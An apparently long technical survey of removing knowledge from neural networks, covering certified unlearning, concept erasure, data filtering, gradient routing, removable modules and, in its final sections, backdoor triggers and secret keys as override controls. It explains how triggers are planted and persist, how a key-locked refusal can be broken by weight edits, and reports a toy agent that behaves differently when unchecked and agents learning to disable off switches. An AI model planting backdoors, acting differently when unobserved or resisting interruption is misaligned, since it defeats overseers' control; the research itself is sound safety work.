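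Even an error of 0.005 can reveal that the data once included a tenth patient, because someone who knows the other nine could calculate the weight that retraining should produce and notice the difference. Guo and colleagues prevent this by adding a random term b·w to the loss during the original training, which shifts the weights by an amount that outsiders don't know. If this noise is large enough compared with the possible error, an observer cannot distinguish the error from the noise, and the model satisfies the definition of approximate unlearning. The errors of successive removals add up, however, so the developer keeps a running total of their maximum possible size and retrains when it exceeds what the noise can hide.

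Guo and colleagues tried this on a million photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and churches. A network trained on public images turned each photograph into a list of numbers, and they removed examples only from the linear classifier on top. Making the classifier able to support more than 10,000 removals before it needed retraining lowered its accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. Each removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for retraining. The guarantee was not very tight, because with ε set to 1, a group of models could be up to 2.7 times as likely after unlearning as after retraining, apart from the small allowance δ.

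The proof requires a convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl. Guo and colleagues also add a penalty on large weights so that the bowl has a single lowest point. Retraining always ends there, and the curvature at the old weights gives a good estimate of where it is. A neural network's loss has many valleys, so leaving out one example could lead training into a different valley, which can't be located from the curvature at the old weights. The curvature matrix H would also have 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion weights.

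### Noise for neural networks

Later researchers proved guarantees that do not require a convex loss. Ren and colleagues describe the most common approach, noisy fine-tuning. The developer fine-tunes the model on the retain set, caps the size of each gradient and adds random noise at each step. After enough steps, whether the starting weights had learned from the forget set has little effect on the final model. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) proves a guarantee of this kind without assuming that the loss is smooth.

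But the noise also damages what the developer wants to keep. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) reports that a small ten-category image classifier's accuracy fell from 88% to below 20%, where random guessing would get 10%, and that 300 further steps of fine-tuning did not restore it. The paper proposes adding noise to one block of the weights at a time, which preserves the guarantee and improves accuracy. It still describes certified methods as hard to scale to very large models.

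A developer could also use differential privacy to limit every example's influence from the start, and then not remove anything. Guo and colleagues compared this with their own method, certified removal, on photographs of house numbers. With ε at about 0.1, a fully private network got 22.7% right, while a network that used private training for its earlier layers and certified removal for the last one got 71.2%. Bourtoule and colleagues object to differential privacy as a substitute for deletion because each example keeps some influence, and reducing that influence to zero would stop the model from learning anything.

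### Erasing a concept

Sometimes the goal is to erase a concept rather than anyone's data. For example, an employer might want the program that sorts its job applications to ignore gender. *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, gives a formula for removing a concept from the list of numbers a network computes for each input. The guarantee covers linear classifiers, which multiply each number by a fixed weight and add up the results. Afterward, no linear classifier can predict the concept with a lower average loss than one that gives the same answer for every input, provided the loss is convex.

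The proof shows that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess if and only if the groups' representations have the same average. A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average representation. If women and men have the same average representation, the classifier therefore gives both groups the same average score. With a convex loss, variation around that score can't reduce the expected loss.

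To make the averages equal, LEACE replaces each list x with

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

where μ is the overall average. W rescales the data so that the numbers are uncorrelated and vary equally, P picks out the part that varies with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. Suppose a network describes each person with two unrelated numbers. The first averages 2 for women and 0 for men, while the second has the same average for both. If there are equally many women and men, the formula sets the first number to 1 for everyone and leaves the second alone. For a concept with two values, LEACE never removes more than one direction, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out, so most other information survives.

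The LEACE researchers applied their method to the representations of short biographies produced by BERT, an older language model. Linear classifiers could then guess gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from about 20 percentage points to 8. But when the researchers retrained the profession classifier on the altered representations, the gap rose again to about 16. The guarantee doesn't rule this out because it makes the averages for women and men equal only across all the biographies, and they may still differ among nurses alone.

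The guarantee also doesn't cover non-linear classifiers. Suppose that after the erasure, one number is 1, 1 and −2 for three women and 0 for three men. Both averages are 0, so a linear classifier trained in the usual way learns nothing from it, but a program that checks whether the number is exactly 0 gets everyone right. Even guessing "woman" for any number above 0.5 gets five out of six right. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* similarly notes that a linear score can still be informative about how people rank, even when the group averages are equal.

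A neural network is itself a non-linear reader, so its later layers might recover a concept erased in an earlier one. The LEACE researchers therefore applied the formula before every layer. When they erased parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from Meta's LLaMA 7B, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. The model clearly relied on the information they removed, but its signals may still have revealed parts of speech in some other way. The researchers suspect that blocking every non-linear reader without damaging other information requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose. LEACE also works as an extra step in the calculation, so anyone with the original weights could leave it out.

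### Adapters and modules for large models

Since a proof for all the weights of a large model is so difficult, some researchers keep the removable data in separate weights. Adapters are small sets of extra weights that a developer trains while the original ones stay fixed. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), uses

W = W̄ + XᵀY

where W̄ is a table of original weights with d rows and d columns, and X and Y have only r rows each. If d is 4,096 and r is 8, the adapter has about 65,000 weights and the original table nearly 17 million. A developer can therefore afford to train and store many adapters.

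*Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) uses LoRA to delete data without immediate retraining. The developer trains an adapter for the network's last layer on slice 1 of the data, then one for the layer before it on slices 1 and 2, and so on, freezing each adapter after training it. If someone asks to delete data in slice 3, the developer switches off every adapter trained on that slice and keeps the first two.

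A deletion from slice 1 would disable all the adapters, so the method trains several copies with the slices in different orders. With three slices, the orders could be 1-2-3, 3-1-2 and 2-3-1. After a deletion from slice 1, the copy trained in the order 2-3-1 still has two working adapters. The experiments used models with up to 13 billion parameters. The deletion is exact only for the fine-tuning data.

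*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) gives each data owner a much larger module. Each owner starts from the same public model, copies its MLP layers and trains the copy on their own data, with everything else frozen. The finished model puts these modules side by side, and a part called the router chooses which ones process each token. To remove an owner's data, the developer deletes that owner's module and the matching row of the router.

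Shi and colleagues built models with up to 37 billion parameters, using public web text and seven other datasets, including news, code and Reddit posts. Across 31 tasks, adding the owners' modules improved on the public model by an average of 41%. Because the modules contribute this much, being able to delete them is more useful than being able to delete a small adapter.

FlexOlmo comes closest to exact unlearning in a large language model, but it deletes a whole dataset at a time. To delete one document, its owner would have to retrain the module or withdraw it, and nobody can remove anything from the public model this way. An optional step can also weaken the guarantee. Shi and colleagues can improve the router by tuning it on public texts that resemble each owner's data. They tune the rows for all the owners together, so a departing owner's data could still slightly influence the other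 rows unless they repeat the tuning.

Separate modules also can't learn from each other's data during training. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains one model on all the sources together but reserves some neurons for each source, which the developer can later set to zero. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) reports that two methods of giving a model removable parts closely match the capabilities of a model that never saw the data. These results are promising, but if some weights learn from every source, testing can show that a deletion works well without proving that those weights kept nothing. Lizzo and Heck still list formal guarantees among the open problems for large language models.

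### When to choose a method with a proof

These methods make most sense when a developer knows before training which data they may have to delete, and can keep that data separate. A hospital that fine-tunes a public language model on patient records could train one adapter for each group of patients, then retrain or drop a group's adapter when a patient in it withdraws consent. It would need enough adapters for the number of requests it expects, and should check that the public model did not already learn from the same records. Modules like FlexOlmo's suit datasets whose licence may expire. Certified removal is a good choice for a simple classifier on top of a fixed network, especially if people expect their data to be removed within seconds.

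There are far fewer options for a model that is already trained. Qiu and colleagues note that SISA and separate adapters can't isolate data the model has already learned. Noisy fine-tuning may reduce accuracy too much. A proof that specific training examples were erased is also of little use when the knowledge to be removed, such as how to culture a pathogen, appears in thousands of documents.

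## Training a network so that parts of its knowledge can be removed

Knowledge that appears in thousands of documents is easiest to deal with before the model learns it. In data filtering, a developer searches the training data for texts on an unwanted subject, such as culturing pathogens, and leaves them out. The model is never trained on them, so the developer doesn't have to find and undo their effects later.

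But each filtered dataset produces only one model. A company that wants to offer a model with virology knowledge to vetted laboratories and withhold that knowledge from everyone else would have to train two models. Researchers have therefore tried to train a single network on all the data while storing its knowledge of chosen subjects in weights that the developer can later delete. They judge the network mainly by how closely it matches, after the deletion, a model trained on filtered data.

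### Data filtering and its mistakes

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtering was meant to keep the models from learning the kind of biology that the WMDP benchmark tests. This biology is harmless in itself but close to what someone would need for a biological weapon.

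Their filter has two steps. First, a program searches each document for keywords that a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on such biology. About 92% of documents contain too few of these keywords to need further checking. A small classifier then reads the rest and removes only those it rates as hazardous, so a public health notice that mentions pathogens can be kept. The classifier needed less than 1% as much computation as training. For the main stage of training, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and removed every document that the keywords flagged, 8.42% of the total.

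The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than chance on WMDP's biology questions when given no list of options. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of related biology text. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, whereas a few hundred steps are usually enough to undo safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either. But because filtering removes facts and not the ability to read, the models could still use hazardous information that someone put into the prompt.

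The filter's mistakes are a bigger problem for developers. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the filter catches 98% of hazardous documents, but that only 44% of the documents it removes are hazardous. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the filter would discard about 8 million of 100 million documents, including 4.5 million harmless ones, many of them presumably useful biology. About 70,000 hazardous documents would still get through.

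A developer who filters training data can let fewer harmful documents through only by removing more harmless ones, and vice versa, unless they pay for better labels. Shilov and colleagues worry most about the harmful documents that get through. Larger models learn more from each example, and research on data poisoning suggests that the number of bad documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. If so, filters would have to become more accurate with every generation of models.

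### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, each example can change every weight. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) lets the developer decide which weights each example can change.

Training programs compute gradients backwards, starting from the loss and working towards the input. The gradient at any point v in the network is a sum over the points u that v feeds into. Gradient routing multiplies each term in that sum by a number α:

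routed gradient at v = Σ α(v, u) × (routed gradient at u) × (rate at which u changes with v)

If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. If the developer sets α to 0 on a connection for virology texts, no learning signal from those texts passes through that connection. α doesn't change the prediction itself, so the model can still use everything it has learned to process a virology text.

Cloud and colleagues turned this into a way to delete knowledge. They add spare neurons to some layers, route the unwanted subject to those neurons throughout training, and then delete the neurons. A few steps of fine-tuning on harmless text repair the damage from the deletion.

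The researchers tried routing on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, using 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine". They confined what the model learned from these tokens to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so at first it damaged the model in general. They then fine-tuned the model on web text for 32 steps and tried to restore its knowledge of biology by training it on two documents. Its final loss was 0.18 above the original level on biology but only 0.03 above it on web text. The deletion therefore removed more knowledge of biology than general ability, although training on two documents is a weak attempt to recover that knowledge.

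### Why unlabelled texts can end up in the right place

Routing virology texts requires labelling them, and a developer could use the same labels to filter the texts out instead. Cloud and colleagues argue that routing still has an advantage, which they call absorption. Once the reserved weights have learned about a subject from some labelled texts, what the network learns from unlabelled texts on that subject tends to be stored there too.

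A model with two weights shows how this could happen. Both weights, a general weight g and a reserved weight r, respond to virology texts. The model predicts g + r, and the right answer is 1. The loss is half the squared error, and each step moves a weight by half its gradient. The developer has labelled two of the three virology texts and missed the other.

| After training on | General weight g | Reserved weight r | Remaining error |
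|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The first labelled text | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The second labelled text | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| The unlabelled text | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0 |

With r deleted, the model predicts 0.125. If a developer had instead filtered out the two labelled texts and trained only on the unlabelled one, the error would have been 1 and g would have risen to 0.5. Further unlabelled texts would move the filtered model's prediction closer to 1 but would not change the routed model, which has no error left to correct. The order of the texts also matters. If the unlabelled text had come first, it would have raised both weights to 0.5, and deleting r would have left g at 0.5.

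Something similar seems to happen in real networks. Cloud and colleagues trained a language model and routed a single token, "California", to one number in the list that represents each token. After training, that number was also associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which they had not routed.

They also tried to make a small model forget children's stories that mention trees or forests. Whenever they labelled only some of these stories, routing removed more of the model's knowledge of them than filtering did, even after they fine-tuned the model on 64 forest stories. However, routing also made the model worse on other stories. With complete labels, filtering was the most robust method.

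Shilov and colleagues measured how much of the knowledge meant for removal ends up outside the reserved weights. They trained a model of 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove, and left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, less than 1% of the unlabeled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network, whereas filtering the training data would have left all of it in. The leak also shrank as the model grew from 8 million parameters to 64 million.

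Shilov and colleagues then looked at the gradients. Unlabeled Spanish text changed the reserved weights far more than English text did, as expected from absorption. But the general weights received updates of similar size from both languages, so the size of the updates can't be the whole explanation. They suspect that the direction of the updates matters too.

In these tests, the researchers hid labels at random. A real classifier is more likely to miss a particular kind of text, such as papers with unusual vocabulary, and the reserved weights might never have learned to recognise that kind. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) comes closer to this problem by using monitors with systematic blind spots, but it studies behaviour rather than knowledge.

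Cloud and colleagues had already routed behaviour in a toy setting. They wanted a program to move around a grid of 25 squares and go to the square with a diamond, not the one with a ghost. They could check where it ended up only in some rounds, and the program could tell which squares they could check. Trained with ordinary rewards, it learned to avoid ghosts when they could check and to seek out nearby ghosts when they couldn't. With routing, it learned to seek diamonds and to seek ghosts in separate modules, and they used only the diamond module afterwards. When they could check 5% of squares, routing worked about as well as the other methods did with six times as much checking.

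### Removing biology from a model of Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues call their version of gradient routing selective gradient masking (SGTM). They reserve a few neurons and part of the attention in every layer for the unwanted subject, and they treat three kinds of training text differently.

| Training text | Weights used to predict | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | All | Reserved only |
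| Labelled as harmless | General only | General only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The rule for harmless texts trains the model to work without the reserved weights, which prepares it for their deletion. The rule for unlabelled texts allows absorption. The original method, by Cloud and colleagues, stops the learning signal partway through the network, which disturbs the gradients of other weights and still lets some general weights learn from unwanted text. SGTM instead computes all the gradients as usual and discards those of the general weights just before the update.

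For a realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. They used Wikipedia's own classifier to label each article by topic, and biology made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer, they reserved 64 of the 4,096 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads for biology. They compared the result with filtering the training data, using either a weak filter that removes only biology articles or a strict one that also removes articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

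At any given level of general performance, the SGTM model was worse at biology than either filtered model. It kept more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered model, but learned less biology from them than the weakly filtered one. This is the best evidence for the method, because a real classifier made the errors in these labels. However, training took about 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

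The researchers then fine-tuned each model on biology until it did as well as a model that had never lost the subject.

| Method | Biology text needed to relearn (million tokens) |
|---|---|
| RMU, which scrambles a trained model's internal signals on unwanted text | 13 |
| Weak filter | 85 |
| Strict filter | 92 |
| SGTM | 92 |

The Wikipedia articles on biology contain roughly 137 million tokens, so relearning the subject after SGTM took about two-thirds as much biology text as the model had originally read. That is as much as a model needs when it has hardly seen any biology, so SGTM meets the relearning standard for removal on this test, while RMU doesn't. Part of the resistance to relearning may reflect the SGTM model's slightly weaker general performance. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a weakly filtered model whose general performance was equally low, the two ended up relearning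 at the same pace.

### One model with several removable modules

Researchers at the company AE Studio developed GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) with Anthropic and published it in July 2026. It gives a model several removable parts, whereas SGTM gives it one. The aim is to control access by giving different users different versions of the same model, so someone has to decide who receives the full one.

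As *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* explains, GRAM adds small extra MLPs, called modules, beside the main MLP in every layer, with one module per sensitive subject. The layer then computes

output = core(x) + m₁E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + …

where core is the main MLP, E₁ and E₂ are the modules, and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Setting m to 0 for virology in every layer removes the virology modules. Unlike a model with a router, GRAM leaves nothing for the network to decide, because the label on each batch of training text determines which module takes part.

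Two probabilities govern the training:

- On a batch of general text, the core weights make the prediction and learn from it. With probability p_cr, a randomly chosen module joins in, so that the core gets used to working both with and without modules.
- On a batch of virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from it, and the core weights learn from it only with probability p_as.

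A third setting controls how often each sensitive subject comes up. In the main experiment the researchers set p_cr to 0.2 and p_as to 0.5, so the core learned from about half of the virology batches. The module was active each time and could absorb much of what there was to learn, so the leak into the core may be less serious than that fraction suggests. A higher p_as makes the full model better at virology but worsens the separation.

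The researchers needed a fair way to compare very different subjects, because a small fall in loss late in training takes far more computation than the same fall early on. They therefore convert losses into training time:

CR(M, D) = L⁻¹(ℓ(M, D)) / L⁻¹(ℓ(B, D))

B is an ordinary model of the same kind, trained on all the data, and ℓ(M, D) is the loss of model M on new texts about subject D. L is a curve fitted to B's loss on D during training, and its inverse, L⁻¹, gives the step at which B reached a given loss. If B trained for 10,000 steps, and a model without its virology module predicts virology texts as well as B did at step 6,000, that model's compute ratio for virology is 0.6. With a perfect method, the ratio would be at least 1 for every subject the user is allowed to access and 0 for every other subject.

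In a first test on children's stories, the model had a ratio of 0.99 on stories about aliens when the module for that topic was on, the same as a model trained on filtered data. When a topic's module was off, the ratio was 0.61, compared with 0.65 after filtering. Even a perfectly filtered model scores far above 0, because much of what helps predict one kind of story also helps predict the others.

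For a more realistic test, the researchers trained a model of 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for specialised code. For comparison, they trained five models on filtered data, one with none of the four subjects and four with one subject each. The single GRAM model came close to matching all five, both on the subjects kept and on those removed, with a fifth of their combined training computation.

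The researchers also fine-tuned the models on about half a million tokens of each forbidden subject. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did. MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to make evenly spread predictions on unwanted texts, lost most of its effect. Half a million tokens is only about an eightieth of what the model had been trained on for each subject, and the researchers expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some knowledge even from a filtered model.

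Four modules that can each be on or off give 2⁴ = 16 model versions. The main results cover six of them, with all modules off, each module on alone, and all four on together. Virology performance was the same with one module on as with four, even though the model had never trained with all four active. This result distinguishes GRAM from a simpler method that did just as well in most of the other tests. For that method, the researchers trained a model on filtered data, froze it and added a LoRA adapter for each subject. It matched GRAM with one adapter in use, but performance generally fell when they combined several. They also warn that adapters may lack the capacity for larger amounts of specialised text.

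Missing labels made a larger difference. When the researchers removed the labels from half of all training data, forbidden subjects had a ratio of 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with either filtering or adapters. For filtering and adapters, they had to treat unlabelled text as harmless. With GRAM, they turned on every module for unlabelled text, and the relevant module seems to have absorbed most of the knowledge.

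The researchers also repeated the experiment at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size, and the ratio for forbidden subjects fell as the models grew. The researchers suggest that small models learn mostly general patterns of language, found in any text, while larger ones also learn facts that appear only in texts on virology. They ran the two largest sizes only once each. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM did unexpectedly well on the subject it was supposed to keep, which they attribute to poorly chosen settings.

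In *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, Anthropic calls these results preliminary. The company has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

SGTM and GRAM require training a model from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (October 2026), Jin, Ma and colleagues propose REX (relocating into removable experts), a method for models that already exist.

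It requires a mixture-of-experts model, which has many small MLPs, called experts, in each layer and a router like FlexOlmo's to choose among them. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of the three models they tested, has 256 such experts in each of its 40 layers and uses eight at a time. REX proceeds as follows:

1. Count how often hazardous texts and general texts use each expert. In every layer, copy the eight experts that hazardous texts favour most strongly, and weaken the originals by multiplying their weights by a number such as 0.5.
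2. Continue training on both kinds of text. Hazardous texts may update only the copies, and general texts may update only the original experts, with the copies switched off. The attention weights stay frozen.
3. During this training, add terms to the loss that push the router to send hazardous text to the copies and to keep general text away from them.
4. Delete the copies.
5. Apply a light round of RMU to the experts that remain.

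The word "moving" slightly overstates what happened to the knowledge. In the biology test on Qwen3.5, the copies stayed fixed during the training, so they learned nothing new. The method worked by letting the knowledge in the originals fade and by changing how the router directed inputs.

Deleting the copies lowered Qwen3.5's score on WMDP's biology questions from 83.2% to 62.9% (guessing would get 25%). The RMU clean-up then lowered it to 32.4%, a larger drop than the deletion caused, but the same clean-up without the earlier steps left the score at 41.6%. Jin and colleagues also checked that they were deleting the right experts. In another model, Intern-S2, removing the copies lowered the score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while removing the same number of other experts at random left it at about 79%.

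They then fine-tuned every model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions that excluded the life sciences. Among the other methods that left Qwen3.5 usable, RMU had removed the most biology knowledge.

| Method applied to Qwen3.5 | Biology score before fine-tuning | Biology score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| RMU | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| REX, copies deleted before fine-tuning | 32.4% | 63.0% |
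| REX, copies put back for fine-tuning and then deleted | 32.4% | 42.8% |

The two rows for REX differ in whether the copies are present during fine-tuning. The smaller rise, from 32.4% to 42.8%, applies to a company that puts the copies back, fine-tunes the complete model and deletes them again just before release. The copies can then absorb some of what the fine-tuning would otherwise restore. The 63.0% result applies to someone who downloads the released model, doesn't have the copies and can fine-tune only what is left.

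That is still well below the 78.3% for RMU, but fine-tuning on text with no life sciences in it brought back more than half of what REX had removed. An attacker would use biology texts and probably recover more. Judged by how easily the knowledge can be relearned, REX has suppressed much of it and removed some. The outcome also varied between models. With the copies put back, the biology score rose from 29.6% to 55.0% in Intern-S2 and from 33.6% to 41.3% in Gemma 4. Qwen3.5's score did not rise in the cybersecurity tests, where there was less knowledge to remove.

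### Knowledge that other knowledge depends on

These methods all assume that hazardous knowledge can be separated from the model's other knowledge. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the failures of ordinary unlearning to the vocabulary and reasoning that hazardous and harmless tasks share. Changing the weights to remove hazardous abilities therefore also damages harmless ones.

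Some of this entanglement is an accident of training, since two subjects may share weights only because nothing in the training process separated them. Routing can prevent this, and the Wikipedia experiment suggests that it does, because the model lost its knowledge of biology but kept much of what it knew about chemistry and medicine.

The rest comes from the subjects themselves. Making a vaccine and making a weapon both require knowing how to grow a virus, and no arrangement of the weights can let a model know this for one purpose but not the other. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing a capability may necessarily harm other capabilities entangled with it, and claim only that routing could make the trade-off less severe than filtering does.

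After REX, Qwen3.5's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 82.4% to 77.2%. Biology and health subjects make up only 15% of the questions but accounted for 57–75% of the fall across the three models. On those subjects, Intern-S2 scored 68.2% after REX and 85.8% after the RMU clean-up alone, while the two versions were within about a point of each other on everything else. Jin and colleagues take this as evidence that RMU suppressed the test answers but left the underlying knowledge in place. That is plausible, but the lower scores also mean that a medical student would find the REX model noticeably less useful.

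Neither SGTM nor GRAM has been tested on the hardest form of the problem, which is removing the dangerous part of a field and leaving the rest. Shilov and colleagues removed all of biology, and the GRAM researchers removed all of virology, including vaccines. These experiments show that a developer can separate one field from another. GRAM partly avoids the difficulty by letting trusted users keep the entire field, but everyone else still loses the harmless part of it.

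Shilov and colleagues expect models trained with SGTM to use hazardous facts supplied in a prompt, as the filtered models did. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal signals on harmful text, helped to prevent this. None of the defences they tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the facts.

### Choosing the subjects in advance

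A developer using GRAM has to pick the sensitive subjects before training starts. If a new kind of cyberattack becomes a concern a year later, the model has no module for it, and its knowledge of the attack may be spread through the core. Removing the cybersecurity module would help only if that module held what the model had learned from the relevant texts.

One precaution would be to create many modules and leave most of them switched on. The GRAM experiments with the children's stories used up to 20 topics. The model still separated them, but it knew slightly more about the switched-off topics as the number of topics increased. The ratio for general stories was about 0.88 throughout, which corresponds to wasting about an eighth of the training. That would be a considerable loss for a large model.

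REX is more flexible because a developer can apply it after a new danger is discovered, but the developer still needs a collection of texts that covers the danger. The available collection was much smaller for cybersecurity than for biology. On hazardous text, the router sent only 35–47% of its weight to the copies in the cybersecurity tests, compared with 65–76% in the biology tests.

### Small models and indirect measurements

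The largest GRAM model has 5 billion parameters, and the SGTM results on Wikipedia come from a model with about 250 million. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* describes experiments on models of 8 and 32 billion parameters as the largest use of gradient routing so far. However, those experiments route gradients into adapters on a frozen model, so they can isolate only what fine-tuning adds. The trends with size are encouraging, but a production model also goes through long stages of further training after learning to predict text. The GRAM researchers don't know whether those stages would strengthen the separation or weaken it.

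Their measure of success is a more serious weakness. Shilov and colleagues considered their models too small for WMDP's questions to be informative, so they relied on prediction loss, as did the GRAM researchers. Loss falls slowly late in training, so a compute ratio of 0.6 can mean only a small increase in loss. If loss is inversely proportional to the tenth root of the number of steps, for example, a model with a ratio of 0.6 has a loss only about 5% higher than the ordinary model's. The loss doesn't show whether such a model could still explain how to grow a virus.

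The ratio also compares each model with an ordinary one of the same size. According to the authors' summary of *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a larger model with a subject removed is still better at that subject in absolute terms than a smaller model with the same subject removed. A falling ratio therefore shows that the method takes away a growing share of what the model would have known. Someone worried about misuse would care about how much knowledge remains, and that increased with model size.

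## Hidden triggers and secret keys as override controls

A developer could also leave sensitive knowledge in the model and train it to use that knowledge only when the prompt contains a secret key. The same technique could make a model refuse a request, shut down or identify its owner on command. Security researchers call a behaviour planted this way a backdoor, and the input that sets it off a trigger. They mostly study backdoors as attacks, in which someone plants a trigger that the model's users don't know about.

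### Proposals for a planted override

Few researchers have proposed backdoors as a general way for authorised people to override a network. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make the most explicit proposal in *Backdoor4Good*. They trained triggers into four language models with 7 to 13 billion parameters to make the models refuse harmful requests, change the style of an answer, give otherwise restricted answers or reveal their identity. They report that the triggers gave them a high degree of control and preserved the models' ordinary performance.

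Li and colleagues want such triggers to be transparent and easy to audit, with readable names such as "[Safety Mode]". But they also describe the trigger as a secret key and list stealthiness as one of its strengths. These aims conflict because a trigger that many auditors can read is likely to leak.

In *Password-Activated Shutdown Protocols for Misaligned Frontier Agents*, Williams, Subramani and Ward propose designing AI agents that shut down safely when given a password.

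Other emergency stops work outside the network. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that blocks the credentials an agent needs for its work, and a 2024 proposal for chips that run only with valid authorisation. Neither requires special training of the model.

A related problem is that an agent rewarded for finishing a task may learn to disable its off button. Orseau and Armstrong (2016) proved in *Safely Interruptible Agents* that some learning methods avoid this. Q-learning, for example, rates each action on the assumption that the agent will choose the best available action afterwards, so an interruption doesn't lower the rating. Another method, Sarsa, uses the action the agent actually takes next, which an interruption can change, but a designer can easily modify Sarsa to be safely interruptible.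 These methods allow an agent to be interrupted but don't erase what it has learned.

### How a trigger comes to govern behaviour

*Backdoor4Good* describes the goal with a simple formula:

output = U(x) if the prompt x contains the trigger, and f(x) otherwise

Here f is the ordinary model and U is the special behaviour, such as refusing. The developer fine-tunes the model on ordinary prompts paired with ordinary answers, and on prompts containing the trigger paired with special answers. The training loss is the loss on the ordinary examples plus a constant times the loss on the triggered ones. Training has to find weights that act like the "if", since nobody writes it into the program, and the trigger is the most reliable difference between the two sets of examples.

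Suppose a model decides whether to refuse by computing

score = 2h − 3k − 1

where h is 1 for a medical question and 0 for any other, and k is 1 if the prompt contains the key. The model refuses when the score is above zero.

| Prompt | Score | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Medical question without the key | 1 | Refusal |
| Medical question with the key | −2 | Answer |
| Other question without the key | −1 | Answer |
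| Other question with the key | −4 | Answer |

The model's medical knowledge is in other weights, which are the same in all four cases. Someone who can change the weights could also break the lock easily by lowering the 2 to 0.9, which would make the model answer medical questions for everyone.

The key itself is more durable. The gradient for its weight is proportional to k, which is zero for any text that doesn't contain the key, so further training on such text leaves that weight unchanged. The protection is less complete in real networks because they share weights between many tasks, but this effect still helps explain why a trigger made of rare words can survive a lot of ordinary training.

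*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces a harmless trigger through the language model Gaperon-8B. The model's developers planted the trigger, nine Latin tokens that make the model switch from English to French, during the original training. Linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal signals, still classified the text as English well into the later layers, so a defence that looked for early signs of French would have missed the trigger.

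*LLM Forensics* (2026), which also studies Gaperon, explains that the trigger redirects an ability the model already has. To understand such a trigger, an auditor needs to find the features that detect it, those that carry its signal through the network and those that reflect the resulting behaviour. The strongest results come from models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Triggers for behaviour more complicated than switching languages may work differently.

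### Ownership marks

The oldest constructive use of backdoors is to show who made a model. Adi, Baum and colleagues proposed using a backdoor as a watermark in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018). To plant a backdoor in an image classifier, someone chooses a small set of images, decides which label the network should give each one and adds them to the training data (*Have You Stolen My Model?*, 2018). An owner who later suspects that a company has copied the model can submit those images to the company's model and check whether it returns the chosen labels.

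With 20 pictures and ten equally likely labels, an unrelated model has a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of giving the same answers for all 20. Its chance of matching ten or more is about 7 in a million, so the mark could still be useful after someone had damaged half of it.

Matching labels alone don't prove who owns the model. A thief could run it on 20 strange pictures, record the labels and claim to have planted them, so the owner needs evidence that they chose the pictures and labels in advance. *ChainMarks* (2025) uses a cryptographic chain to secure watermarks. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) tests several models that each have their own labels for the same trigger inputs, which could help an owner trace a leaked copy to a particular customer.

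*Removing Backdoor-Based Watermarks in Neural Networks with Limited Data* (2020) studies how to remove these marks with only a small amount of data. *Backdoor4Good* argues that backdoor-based watermarks often survive fine-tuning better than watermarks added while a model generates text. This makes them useful evidence against a casual copier, though a determined thief has a strong reason to look for them.

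### A secret prefix that preserves refusals

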